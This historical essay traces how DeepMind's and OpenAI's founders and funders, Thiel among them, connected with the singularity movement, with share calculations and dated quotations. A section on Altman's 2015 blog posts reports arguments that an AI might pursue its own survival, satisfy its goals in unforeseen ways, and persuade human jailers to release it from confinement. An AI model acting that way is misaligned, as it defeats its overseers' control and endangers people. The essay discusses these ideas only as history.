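Published accounts of Thiel's investment give about the same amount, in different currencies. Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. At the early 2011 exchange rate of about $1.60 to the pound, Thiel's share was about $2.25 million, the figure Business Insider gives, following the *Times*. Blockworks, following Mallaby, gives the rounded figure of $2.3 million, from Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, in December 2010, "in return for nearly half of DeepMind".

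The company's filings confirm the amount and correct the stake. In its annual return for September 2011, DeepMind (2011) listed three funds belonging to Founders Fund, with 1,799,861, 639,259 and 32,878 preferred shares (a class that usually gives investors a claim ahead of ordinary shareholders). At the first-round price of £0.5714 a share, that comes to

$$(1{,}799{,}861+639{,}259+32{,}878)\times £0.5714 \approx £1.41\text{ million}$$

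DeepMind's *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012) give the total number of shares at the end of that month as 6,383,752, which makes it possible to calculate each shareholder's stake.

| Holder, September 2011 | Shares | Cost at first-round price | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (three funds) | 2,471,998 | £1.41m | 38.7% |
| Other holders of preferred shares | 525,000 | £0.30m | 8.2% |
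| Hassabis | 2,222,500 | – | 34.8% |
| All other ordinary shares | 1,164,254 | – | 18.2% |

Founders Fund thus owned well under half of DeepMind, though more than Hassabis did. The phrase "nearly half" may refer to all the preferred shares, which together made up 46.9 per cent.

Hodson's total of £2 million is harder to confirm, because the preferred shares account for only £1.71 million. But Companies House lists the company's share capital as £280.00 on 22 December 2010 and £638.38 on 25 February 2011. Each share had a face value of a hundredth of a penny, so DeepMind issued about 3.58 million new shares between those dates, including about 587,000 ordinary ones. If the buyers paid the same price for all of them, the company raised £2.05 million. The dates also suggest that the parties agreed in December, the month Mallaby gives, and that DeepMind issued the shares in February, six months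 after the Summit.

Hodson and Business Insider call Thiel the investor, but the shareholder was his venture capital firm, which invests other people's money and has to justify its choices to them. Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm who had founded PayPal with Thiel, joined DeepMind's board in the spring of 2011. The other first-round investors included Poggio, the scientist whose work Hassabis had praised in the interview, and whose 175,000 shares would have cost about £100,000. Most of the first money therefore came through the singularity movement's main backer, but some came from a scientist in the field on which Hassabis had based his talk.

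It is doubtful that Thiel acted on belief in the singularity alone. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, reports that he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he had given up on investing further because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer could understand the first reason but found the second bizarre for 2012. The price had risen, though. In its return for that year, DeepMind (2012) recorded a second class of preferred shares at £3.5237 each, six times what the first investors had paid.

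Founders Fund broke a promise to invest $10 million in the third round, for which Hassabis hoped to raise $65 million, according to Blockworks. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, and DeepMind came close to missing its payroll. Thiel might have paid the higher price if his greatest fear had been a late singularity, but he behaved more like an investor who had liked AGI while investing in it was cheap and unfashionable.

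Founders Fund kept its shares. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports that the fund held 4,490,487 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares, or 27 per cent, when Google bought the company in January 2014. Hassabis held 3,435,605. Google paid roughly $600 million, or about $37 a share, some forty times the first-round price. Hodson puts the early investors' return a little higher, at 5,000 per cent.

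Some accounts name Jaan Tallinn, along with Thiel, as one of DeepMind's first funders. Tallinn has corrected this, saying that he did not take part in the first round. His investment fund bought shares in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, which would have been around 164,000 shares at the time of the sale. DeepMind's financial accounts support this timing, since they show that he joined the board on 23 December 2011, five days before the company issued new shares. The board seat gave Tallinn, who took the dangers of AI very seriously, more of a voice than a 1 per cent stake would suggest.

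### Hassabis and the "Singularity crowd"

Hassabis took part in the movement by speaking at the Summit, and he raised money from its chief backer after its best-known thinker introduced them. Few AI company founders had closer contact with the movement. Mallaby, however, does not think Hassabis shared its beliefs, and writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd" (quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*).

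The evidence from 2010 mostly fits. In the interview with Kurzweil's site, which would have welcomed talk of the singularity, Hassabis discussed AGI and neuroscience. He did not mention an intelligence explosion, longer lives or a date for superintelligence, and the word "singularity" appears only in the name of the conference. By then, Legg had written about the intelligence explosion in his thesis and given a talk on the singularity to neuroscientists. But the interview was short and about a research method, so Hassabis's omissions do not prove much.

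Hodson goes further than Mallaby and calls the lecture an "alibi" for meeting Thiel. Hodson had spoken to 25 people, most of whom did not want to be named, and Hassabis had refused to be interviewed. Hassabis's later remark about a year of preparation supports Hodson's account of why he wanted to be at the Summit, but it doesn't show that the lecture was insincere. Hassabis told Kurzweil's site that he had begun his doctorate in 2005 because it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint" for AGI. Charles Matthews, a Go player who knew him at Cambridge in the 1990s, told Hodson that at 20 Hassabis was already working out what had to be in place before he could go into AI at the level he wanted. Hodson also points out that DeepMind's research used the lecture's idea about replaying experience. Hassabis would probably have given much the same lecture if there had been no potential investors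 in the audience.

So he was sincere about AGI, but that did not commit him to believing in the singularity. Thiel was impatient for the singularity and could interpret a plan to build AGI as a promise of it. They did not have to settle this difference before Thiel invested.

Mallaby does credit Hassabis with one of the movement's beliefs, that safe AI was most likely in a "singleton" scenario, in which a single project builds superintelligence before anyone else and has no rivals to race against. Hassabis imagined elite scientists working on nothing else in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project. Mallaby does not say in this passage when Hassabis first thought of this, and he may have picked it up after 2010, from Legg or from people he met through the Summit. The idea resembles the plan that Legg had attributed to the Singularity Institute, and rejected, in 2009.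 Although Hassabis was never part of the movement, he may have been closer to the institute on this question than Legg was.

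## How DeepMind has described its purpose since 2010

In August 2010 Hassabis told the Singularity Summit that he wanted to build AGI. On its early single-page website, DeepMind instead said it was "building general-purpose learning algorithms" and expected its first commercial applications to be in mobile social gaming, according to a CNN Money report that Nicholson (2014) reposted on a blog.

A general-purpose learning algorithm is a program that can learn many different tasks from experience, without a programmer writing separate instructions for each. The phrase describes a broadly applicable method, whereas "AGI" usually implies a machine as capable as a person. Researchers can also test their progress by giving the same program another game and seeing whether it learns to play. An academic could join such a project without having to defend the idea of human-level AI to colleagues.

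In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar describe DeepMind's original goal as replicating human intelligence, with a system that would imitate and eventually outperform people at every cognitive ability, from vision and planning to empathy. Such a machine would come close to superintelligence. Suleyman was writing after these aims had become respectable, but his account fits what Legg and Hassabis were saying in 2010. He recalls that AI then seemed to belong to "a few cloistered academics and wild-eyed science fiction fans". He writes that he spent the next decade arguing "behind closed doors" that the technology could have dire consequences if nobody could contain it.

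The mention of gaming was partly a disguise, but Hodson reports that Hassabis had also sketched a business model in which DeepMind would design games to pay for its research.

### Legg's answers on risk

Legg still discussed AGI openly with people who already took it seriously. In 2011 a LessWrong user emailed AI experts a list of questions about risk, and Legg replied. The introduction to his answers mentioned his thesis and the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize he had won, but not DeepMind, which he had co-founded the year before.

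Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He expected the people who understood the first human-level system to scale it up well beyond human ability, after which the machine would probably improve itself. He did not know how quickly this would happen, or whether diminishing returns would prevent it.

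The questioner also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, as Yudkowsky wanted. Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Nobody agreed on how a human-level AI would work, so he thought any abstract analysis of its safety would be shaky. One reader objected that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it, since researchers could study a range of designs and verify that they were safe before exploring them. But that would work only if researchers could learn enough without building anything, which Legg doubted.

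Legg thought that too few people were aware of the risks, but he also worried that if awareness spread, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. That worry would have given him a reason other than embarrassment not to advertise AGI, though he did not connect it with DeepMind's website.

Legg suggested that a sign of human-level AI getting close would be a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived, and carry its understanding from one game to another. So the games that DeepMind presented to the public as a commercial application were also, for Legg, a test of progress towards AGI. An early DeepMind program called DQN later learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen, according to Google DeepMind's "about" page. It did not meet the second part of Legg's test. Hodson writes that in the game Breakout, the program would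 fail if somebody moved the virtual paddle even slightly higher.

On the last day of 2011, Legg predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learned. But when a previous interviewer asked him for a follow-up after Google bought DeepMind, Legg replied that the company was not doing any media at the time.

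### The sale to Google

By the time of its sale in January 2014, DeepMind's website described it as "a cutting edge artificial intelligence company" that used machine learning and systems neuroscience to create "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" (quoted in AFP, 2014). TechRadar's *Google buys AI start-up DeepMind* lists the first applications as "simulations, e-commerce and games", so DeepMind had widened its commercial plans. None of the seven search terms appears in these quotations, but the wording resembles the title of Hassabis's Summit talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", with "general-purpose learning algorithms" in place of "AGI".

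A Google spokeswoman confirmed the purchase to AFP but declined to comment further. Google had hired Ray Kurzweil in 2012, as Reuters noted in its report on the sale (Oreskovic and Roumeliotis 2014), so it was not hostile to the singularity movement. DeepMind had chosen its cautious wording before Google bought it.

Hodson reports that in the year before the sale, the two companies privately negotiated and signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior barristers in London had drafted the contract, which gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. Neither company had published the members' names.

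Hodson relied on an anonymous source for the terms. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about the agreement, but told him that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". The contract is not public, so "AGI" may be the source's word rather than the contract's. Still, DeepMind used some of its bargaining power to settle who would control a machine that many researchers considered remote, which is hard to explain unless its founders thought they might build one. Google's signature is weaker evidence of such a belief, because a company that didn't expect the machine to exist could give up control of it and expect to lose little.

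Suleyman later tried to set up a more public form of oversight. In a 2023 interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, he described a Google ethics board of nine independent members, which took two years to arrange and would have had no legal power to block a technology. Within about a week of the announcement, protests over one appointment led several members to resign, and the project ended.

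### "Solve intelligence"

Hodson writes that DeepMind had the same mission statement in November 2010 as in 2019, which was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. A March 2026 *Guardian* review of Mallaby's book reports instead that the mission changed depending on who was being pitched.

The dated texts suggest that the goal stayed the same while the wording changed. Hodson cites no document from 2010, and the sentences that reporters took from the website in 2014 do not include the slogan. In Blockworks' account of DeepMind's fundraising, a researcher dismissed Hassabis's idea for "solving intelligence", but that phrase may be Mallaby's, written many years later. In an early report of the full slogan, from after the sale, the International Business Times said Hassabis used it at a Google Zeitgeist event and compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme. The comparison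 in Mallaby's account is to the Manhattan Project. Both projects were huge efforts with a single goal, but Apollo was public and did not produce a weapon.

The slogan continued to vary. WARC's *Intelligence is an engineering problem*, written for people in marketing, says DeepMind's goal is to "solve intelligence and make the world a better place". In a profile for the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits concerned with responsible AI, DeepMind described "a scientific mission to push the boundaries of AI", with no end point. The profile, titled *DeepMind*, also mentions early backing from "some of the most successful technology entrepreneurs in the world", without naming Thiel.

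"Solve intelligence" can mean explaining how intelligence works (a scientific aim) or building it (an engineering one). Hassabis's plan to borrow the brain's methods needed both, so the phrase would have made sense to neuroscientists as well as programmers. It doesn't specify a machine, date or level of ability, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

The second half, "Use that to solve everything else", is bolder. It promises much the same thing as Good's remark about the last invention people would need to make, but leaves out the intelligence explosion and the condition that the machine be docile. Someone who expected the singularity could recognise it in the slogan, while someone who expected better software could take "everything else" to mean a list of applications. Hassabis has supplied such a list. Hodson quotes him as telling the *Observer* that he expected AGI to master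 "cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macro-economics [and] financial systems".

In December 2017 Hassabis showed the two-part mission on a slide at Neural Information Processing Systems, a machine-learning conference in California with eight thousand attendees. David Runciman, who attended for the London Review of Books, described the mood as one of "remorselessly practical problem-solving". He thought the field had advanced quickly partly because researchers had set aside the old question of what true intelligence is. The conference was also a job fair, with recruiters from Google, Facebook and the large Chinese companies.

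After showing the slide, Hassabis talked about chess and Go for forty minutes. His new program, AlphaZero, had learned chess by playing against itself, and after four hours it could beat the best rival program. At the end he returned to healthcare, science and energy, but gave no details. Runciman took "solving" intelligence to mean turning it into a tool that machines could use, and he doubted that AlphaZero was a step towards that. A chess player can see everything relevant on the board, whereas people outside games also have to decide which problems are worth solving. But Hassabis had given the specialists a result they could judge for themselves, whatever they thought of the slogan. That was a good way to recruit academics, who might have hesitated to join a laboratory that promised the singularity.

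### Sceptical researchers and a nervous public

Legg had written in his thesis that superintelligent machines were an almost taboo subject among researchers. In his 2011 interview, he said the obstacle to serious work on AGI risk was more cultural than financial. He expected the subject to remain "fringe" until people began to believe that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes.

The three founders gave a milder account of their colleagues' attitudes in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, an essay for the website Edge (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They wrote that some researchers had cheered them on from the start, while others had been "very skeptical". They thought the climate had since improved so much that some people were becoming too optimistic. Human-level AI was not just around the corner, they wrote, and solving the remaining problems would take a generation of talented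 researchers. At the end of 2011, Legg still thought 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI. "A generation" is vague enough to cover that estimate, but few readers of the essay would have guessed that Legg had recently expected success so soon.

In the essay, the founders wrote that they had been "standing up for the idea" that the safety and ethics of AI deserved serious thought, and that they welcomed the extra time to deal with the questions that would arise. They attributed the "doomsday images" in the media partly to Hollywood.

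Hodson provides the most direct evidence that DeepMind deliberately restrained its language. Some of its researchers complained that they needed several layers of internal approval before submitting a paper. Hodson writes that DeepMind believed it had to proceed carefully "to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI", but he does not attribute this to a particular person. This worry concerned how the public would react to the company's own goal, and a company with no connection to the singularity movement could have shared it.

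DeepMind did little to hide its connections with the movement. Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, advised the ethics research unit that DeepMind launched in 2017. A page for its podcast, *Towards the future*, links to Legg's talk at "the 2010 Singularity Summit".

### Suleyman on superintelligence as a distraction

Suleyman was the founder who most openly disliked public arguments about superintelligence. In 2015, while in charge of DeepMind's applied work, he said that existential risk, meaning the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" (quoted in Business Insider, *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity*). He compared AI to washing machines and tractors, describing it as a tool whose abilities people would control and limit. Eight years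 later he was blunter, saying there were "like 101 more practical issues" to talk about (Confino, 2023, *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*).

He told Wiblin that he had attended the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford in 2011, which he thought might have been the first proper conference on AGI safety. People there passed round a "scrappy sheet of paper" and wrote down when they expected AGI. He spoke of "we in the AGI safety community", and put the chance of some kind of existential threat over a decade at "a nontrivial percentage". He saw no evidence yet of a runaway intelligence explosion that would require developers to slow down, and was more concerned in the short term about people misusing AI.

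In the interview, Suleyman also objected to "the obsession with superintelligence" because he thought people in policy circles had heard about recursive self-improvement or AGI taking over, found it completely speculative and decided that the subject was not for them. Some had barely heard of AGI but knew about paperclips, a reference to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them. He recommended talking about misuse instead.

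Suleyman, a DeepMind founder, is saying here that some of the movement's main ideas put officials off, which supports the explanation that companies chose their words for their audiences. But he said it almost four years after he left DeepMind, and he was discussing how to argue for regulation, not how to write a mission statement. He criticised talk of superintelligence and self-improvement but did not use the word "singularity" in those remarks.

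Suleyman's terms changed with his work. In *The Coming Wave*, he and Bhaskar defined AGI strictly, as the point at which an AI can perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. They proposed "artificial capable intelligence" for an earlier stage, when AI could carry out many complex tasks but was still far from fully general. At Inflection, the company he founded after leaving Google, he told Wiblin that "we're not trying to build a superintelligence". In 2023 he considered the word "superintelligence" harmful to the policy debate, but by the end of 2025, as head of AI at Microsoft, he was promoting "humanist superintelligence". He presented this to Bloomberg (2025) as part of Microsoft's tradition of being careful. In Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* (2025), he called superintelligence that people could not control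 an "anti-goal".

### Since the merger with Google Brain

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the new Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the combined group would "significantly accelerate our progress", according to The Verge's *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. Brain had worked on both research and Google's products, and the merged laboratory had to do the same.

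On its "about" page in November 2026, Google DeepMind wrote that AI, "and ultimately artificial general intelligence (AGI)", could drive one of the greatest transformations in history. The founders had used the same term in 2010. The laboratory aimed to build the next generation of AI "safely and responsibly". The page omitted "Solve intelligence" but kept a weaker version of the slogan's second half, promising that AI would benefit everyone and help solve "the biggest challenges facing humanity". The company also promised "transformative products", which the old slogan had not mentioned.

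Only three of DeepMind's texts are complete enough to show which of the seven search terms are missing.

| Text | Search terms present |
|---|---|
| The founders' Edge essay, 2015 | "benefit", "safe" |
| The two-part mission slide, December 2017 | none |
| The "about" page, November 2026 | "AGI", "benefit", "safe" |

The essay and the slide were meant for particular audiences, so the table cannot show a steady trend. But it does not fit the idea that DeepMind gradually abandoned its early language. "AGI" had moved from a talk at the Summit and a private contract to a public page. By 2026 the term was also less likely to make a laboratory look eccentric. Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division* described AGI as something the whole industry was chasing.

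The "about" page still listed Hassabis as chief executive, although he had stepped down on 5 August 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes a major restructuring after delays to new models and the departure of several prominent employees. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

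Hassabis wrote that he had been working towards AGI his whole life and now felt it was "close at hand", and that he hoped people would get the next steps right so that it went well for humanity (9to5Google, 2026). He had also begun to speak of the "foothills of the singularity", a remark mentioned in Hybrid Horizons' *The Singularity Already Happened*. 9to5Google also quoted Pichai as saying that the new role would let Hassabis put his "full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI". In his own post, Kavukcuoglu wrote about "our Gemini models, frontier AI research, and the products we build".

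## How OpenAI's founders came to take superintelligence seriously, 2012 to 2015

Most of OpenAI's founders encountered the singularity movement's ideas secondhand, unlike DeepMind's Legg, who had heard Yudkowsky speak, and Hassabis, who had looked for money at the Singularity Summit. Elon Musk learned of the danger of superintelligence from Hassabis, Sam Altman read about it, and Greg Brockman discussed it in a reading group at work. They still took it seriously enough to found a laboratory in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google to build a superintelligence first.

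### Musk's lunch with Hassabis

*Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), reports that Musk and Hassabis met in about 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund, which had also invested in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis then arranged a tour of SpaceX, and the two men had lunch in the canteen.

Musk told Hassabis that he wanted to settle Mars so that people would survive a catastrophe on Earth. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, adapted from his biography of Musk, Isaacson (2023) lists the possible catastrophes as a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation, and writes that Hassabis told Musk to add AI. Metz and colleagues report a sharper reply from Hassabis, that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there.

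According to Isaacson, Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. Metz and colleagues give nearly the same motive and add that he broke his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

Musk's tie to the movement was his acquaintance with Hassabis, which had large consequences. He had also taken money from the movement's chief backer, but that money was for rockets. Hassabis had not mentioned superintelligence in his 2010 interview with Kurzweil's website, but two years later he was apparently willing to raise it in private with Musk, a rich potential investor.

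### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk began raising the danger with his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, at whose house he often stayed. They argued about it in front of other guests at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines, and thought it would be the next stage of evolution if machines surpassed people. Musk said that human consciousness was precious and that machines might extinguish it. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone biased in favour of his own species. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk told the story again in court in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

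Both positions had existed within the singularity movement. Page's hope for a merger was close to transhumanism and Musk's fear was close to Yudkowsky's, though either man could have arrived at his view without being a member.

Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, but Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, put it in July 2015. The date affects what Musk was reacting to. In Isaacson's account, he had already fallen out with Page over AI when he heard, at the end of 2013, that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner on DeepMind's board, tried to raise money to stop the sale, and spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis from an upstairs closet at a party in Los Angeles. Musk told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry."

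After the sale, Musk sat on a board meant to oversee the safety of DeepMind's work. Isaacson writes that the board met only once, at SpaceX, and that Musk thought it worthless and so began hosting dinners about how to counter Google. By Isaacson's account, the dinners had begun before Musk met President Obama in May 2015 and urged him to regulate AI. But Metz and colleagues date the board's first meeting to 14 August 2015. If they are right, disappointment with the board cannot have prompted the dinners, though losing DeepMind to Google could have.

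Musk feared both AI that nobody could control and AI under Page's control. He testified in 2026 that in 2015 there had been "no counterbalance" to Google in AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). As a litigant, he had an interest in presenting his motives well, but Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) gives a similar account, attributing OpenAI's founding in large part to a wish to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis.

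### Altman's posts of February 2015

Altman was running Y Combinator (YC), a company that funds and advises start-ups. He published a blog post, "AI", in February 2014, the month after Google bought DeepMind, and two much more alarmed posts a year later. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

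Altman thought a superintelligent machine could wipe people out without being hostile to them. It might be indifferent to people and destroy them while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could use resources that people need. He compared this to people washing their hands without any ill will towards bacteria.

Altman then explained how a machine might come to have a dangerous goal. Most AI programs try to maximize a "fitness function", and somebody might one day choose "survive and reproduce". Even if nobody did, a machine might try to survive because surviving would help it achieve most other goals. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had also learned that programs often satisfy their fitness functions in ways nobody predicted. Even a harmless-sounding goal could therefore lead to disaster.

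Altman described AI progress as "a double exponential function". He reasoned that people were improving programs and computers exponentially, and that self-improving software would also improve itself exponentially. An ordinary exponential might run 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, while a double exponential might run 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. He thought development could look slow for years and "then all of a sudden go vertical". He gave no measurements to support this, and acknowledged that the change might be so gradual that people would barely notice it.

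In a footnote to the second post he suggested a way to guess the date. The reader was to assume that a brain has 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) and that an average neuron fires five times a second, and then ask when computers would be able to simulate that:

$$10^{14}\times 5 = 5\times 10^{14}\ \text{signals per second}$$

If a computer needed only one operation per signal, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, at 10^15 operations per second, was already fast enough. The missing part would then be the algorithm, and Altman thought that people might be either completely off track or "one algorithm away". He guessed that superhuman machines were probably still decades off.

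Little of this was new to anyone who had followed the movement.

| Altman's point in 2015 | An earlier version |
|---|---|
| Self-improving software might suddenly leave people behind | Good's intelligence explosion |
| A machine could destroy people without wishing them harm | Yudkowsky's worry about capable machines with indifferent goals |
| People are the weak link in any plan to confine a machine | Vinge's prisoner with slow-thinking jailers |
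| What happens with the first such machine will be very important | Legg's wish to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible |
| People might upload themselves and live for ever in computers | The Extropians' discussions of uploading |

Altman's references give some clues to where he found the ideas, which resemblances alone cannot show. He called Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the year before, the best thing he had seen on the subject, and it discusses most of the same ideas. On confinement, he referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments". He did not name Yudkowsky, who had made these well known by playing a confined machine in text conversations and persuading some of his opponents to let him out.

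At the end of the second post, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei. The others included Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and a prominent figure in effective altruism. Altman did not say what any of them had changed, so the acknowledgements show only that he knew them. Together with his praise of Bostrom, they make Altman the OpenAI founder with the best-documented tie to the movement's thinking before the company existed, though that tie came from reading and some acquaintance rather than from taking part in the movement.

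Neither post contains the words "singularity", "transhuman" or "AGI". Altman discussed human extinction, uploading and the possibility that intelligent machines had already wiped out life on other planets, so he can hardly have left those words out for fear of sounding eccentric. In a footnote he explained that he preferred "machine intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" seemed to imply that the thing was "not real or not very good". Goertzel had disliked the word "artificial" for much the same reason. MIRI also had "machine intelligence" in its name, but the footnote doesn't suggest that Altman borrowed the term from there.

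In the second post, on regulation, Altman wanted governments to watch for groups making unusual progress, require safeguards such as human approval for each round of self-improvement, and fund safety research. He wrote that good regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". He did not propose to start a laboratory, but anyone who believes that the first machine matters most and doubts that governments will act has a reason to build it. Legg had reasoned in a similar way before DeepMind.

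### Thiel's part

Altman also knew Thiel, who admired him. Thiel told the journalist Keach Hagey that "we should treat him as more of a messiah figure". Kirkus Reviews quotes the remark in its review of *The Optimist*, Hagey's biography of Altman. The remark is not evidence that Thiel taught Altman anything about AI.

The financial tie is clearer, because OpenAI named Thiel at its launch among the donors who had together committed $1 billion. Thiel, the movement's main backer, had therefore supported both DeepMind and the laboratory set up to compete with its owner. His fund had been DeepMind's main early investor and stood to make a profit. At OpenAI, by contrast, he was one of several donors to a nonprofit, alongside Musk, Altman and companies such as Amazon Web Services, so the project did not depend on his view of the singularity.

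### Brockman's reading group

Greg Brockman's interest in AI began with Alan Turing. In *My path to OpenAI*, which he wrote about a year after leaving the payments company Stripe, Brockman recalls reading Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence during a gap year after high school. The paper inspired him to write a chatbot that could talk convincingly about the weather, but he found no technique that would take it further and gave up. He said much later that he had been struck by Turing's suggestion that people should build a machine that learns like a child, because nobody could write down all the rules it would need.

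In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, Brockman said that he had spent a lot of time thinking about AI safety, which was "more philosophy at the time", and had run a weekly reading group at Stripe on thought experiments published online. He did not name the writers or the sites. The reading group is a plausible but unconfirmed link to Yudkowsky's site, LessWrong, since Bostrom and others had also put such work on the web. Brockman was speaking more than ten years afterwards, and he does not mention the group in his earlier memoir. He does say there that "moving humanity to safe human-level AI" was the one problem he could imagine working on for the rest of his life.

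Technical results mattered to Brockman at least as much. On the podcast Cheeky Pint he described himself as an outsider who in 2013 and 2014 kept seeing articles about new uses of deep learning and did not know what the term meant. He asked two friends in the field, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, and they recommended things to read. The most useful was a textbook by Michael Nielsen, and Brockman practised what he learned in online machine-learning contests. When a sceptical friend told him that simple algorithms with lots of data did just as well, Brockman put his phone in airplane mode and had it translate text seen through the camera.

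Brockman's friend Olah had appeared at the 2012 Singularity Summit, but the help Brockman describes getting from him was with neural networks. Brockman also found that some of the smartest people he knew from college, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were working on AI, and he took that as "a strong signal" that something was happening.

Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder, who had also read Altman's drafts, asked Brockman to talk to Altman before deciding to leave. In June 2015 Altman told Brockman that YC was going ahead with an AI laboratory. When Brockman asked what it was for, Altman replied, "To build safe human-level AI," and Brockman decided at once that he had found his partner. Altman had been writing about superhuman machines four months earlier, and "human-level" is a more modest goal. But Brockman used the same phrase for his own ambition, so he may have remembered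 Altman's answer in his own words.

The conversation also shows that, if Musk and Page argued in July 2015, Altman was already planning a laboratory before Page called Musk a specieist. The insult may explain why Musk joined the project, but it doesn't explain why Altman began planning it.

### The dinner in Menlo Park

About a month after that call, Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park. Brockman lists Musk, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Ilya Sutskever among the guests. Metz and colleagues place the meeting with Musk at the Rosewood hotel, while Isaacson describes a small dinner in Palo Alto. These accounts may not all describe the same evening. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says that there were many dinners about AI that year, many of them with Musk, and that this one has been "mythologized".

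The guests discussed how far off human-level AI was and what kind of organisation could ensure it was beneficial. Brockman writes that they decided the organisation had to do leading research and should be a nonprofit, so that no other incentive would dilute its mission. They asked whether anyone could still build a first-rate laboratory from scratch, and concluded that it was "not obviously impossible".

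Isaacson reports another conclusion, that many independent AI systems would be safer than a few controlled by large corporations, because they would check one another. Musk therefore wanted OpenAI to publish its source code. Favouring many systems was a departure from the single project that Legg had attributed to the Singularity Institute and that Hassabis also favoured. It also fits badly with Altman's posts. Having many systems is safer only if they remain about equally capable, and if software can improve itself extremely fast, the first system to do so may get too far ahead for the others to check it. So the founders shared the movement's worry but did not agree on the theory behind it.

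### Sutskever, Schulman and Zaremba

Brockman remembers Sutskever as "a source of grounding" at the dinner, a technical expert who could explain what existing systems could and could not do. When Brockman asked for a definition of supervised deep learning, Sutskever called it a way to solve almost any problem of the form "map X to Y", where X might be an image and Y a category. This definition does not show whether Sutskever had a view on superintelligence.

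According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified in May 2026 that Sutskever, then at Google, would agree to leave and then waver, before finally accepting by text message just before the launch. His hesitation does not show whether he doubted the goal, the new organisation or the wisdom of giving up a good job, and none of this connects him with the movement.

John Schulman enjoyed Isaac Asimov's science fiction when he was young, but so did many engineers who never thought about the singularity. Assigning him or Wojciech Zaremba any of the four kinds of tie would be guesswork.

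### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot reproduced the post in *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023).

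Altman's statement is the strongest statement of a link between the movement and OpenAI because it comes from one of the company's two co-chairs. Alton repeats it in the *Spectator* article *The end is nigh* as a credit to Yudkowsky's influence. But Yudkowsky had no part in the company and thought its launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. Altman was also taunting Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AGI, by telling him he had done more than anyone to speed it up. Smoking Robot treated the statement as a move in a public quarrel. Altman wrote it more than seven years after OpenAI's launch and did not explain what Yudkowsky had done.

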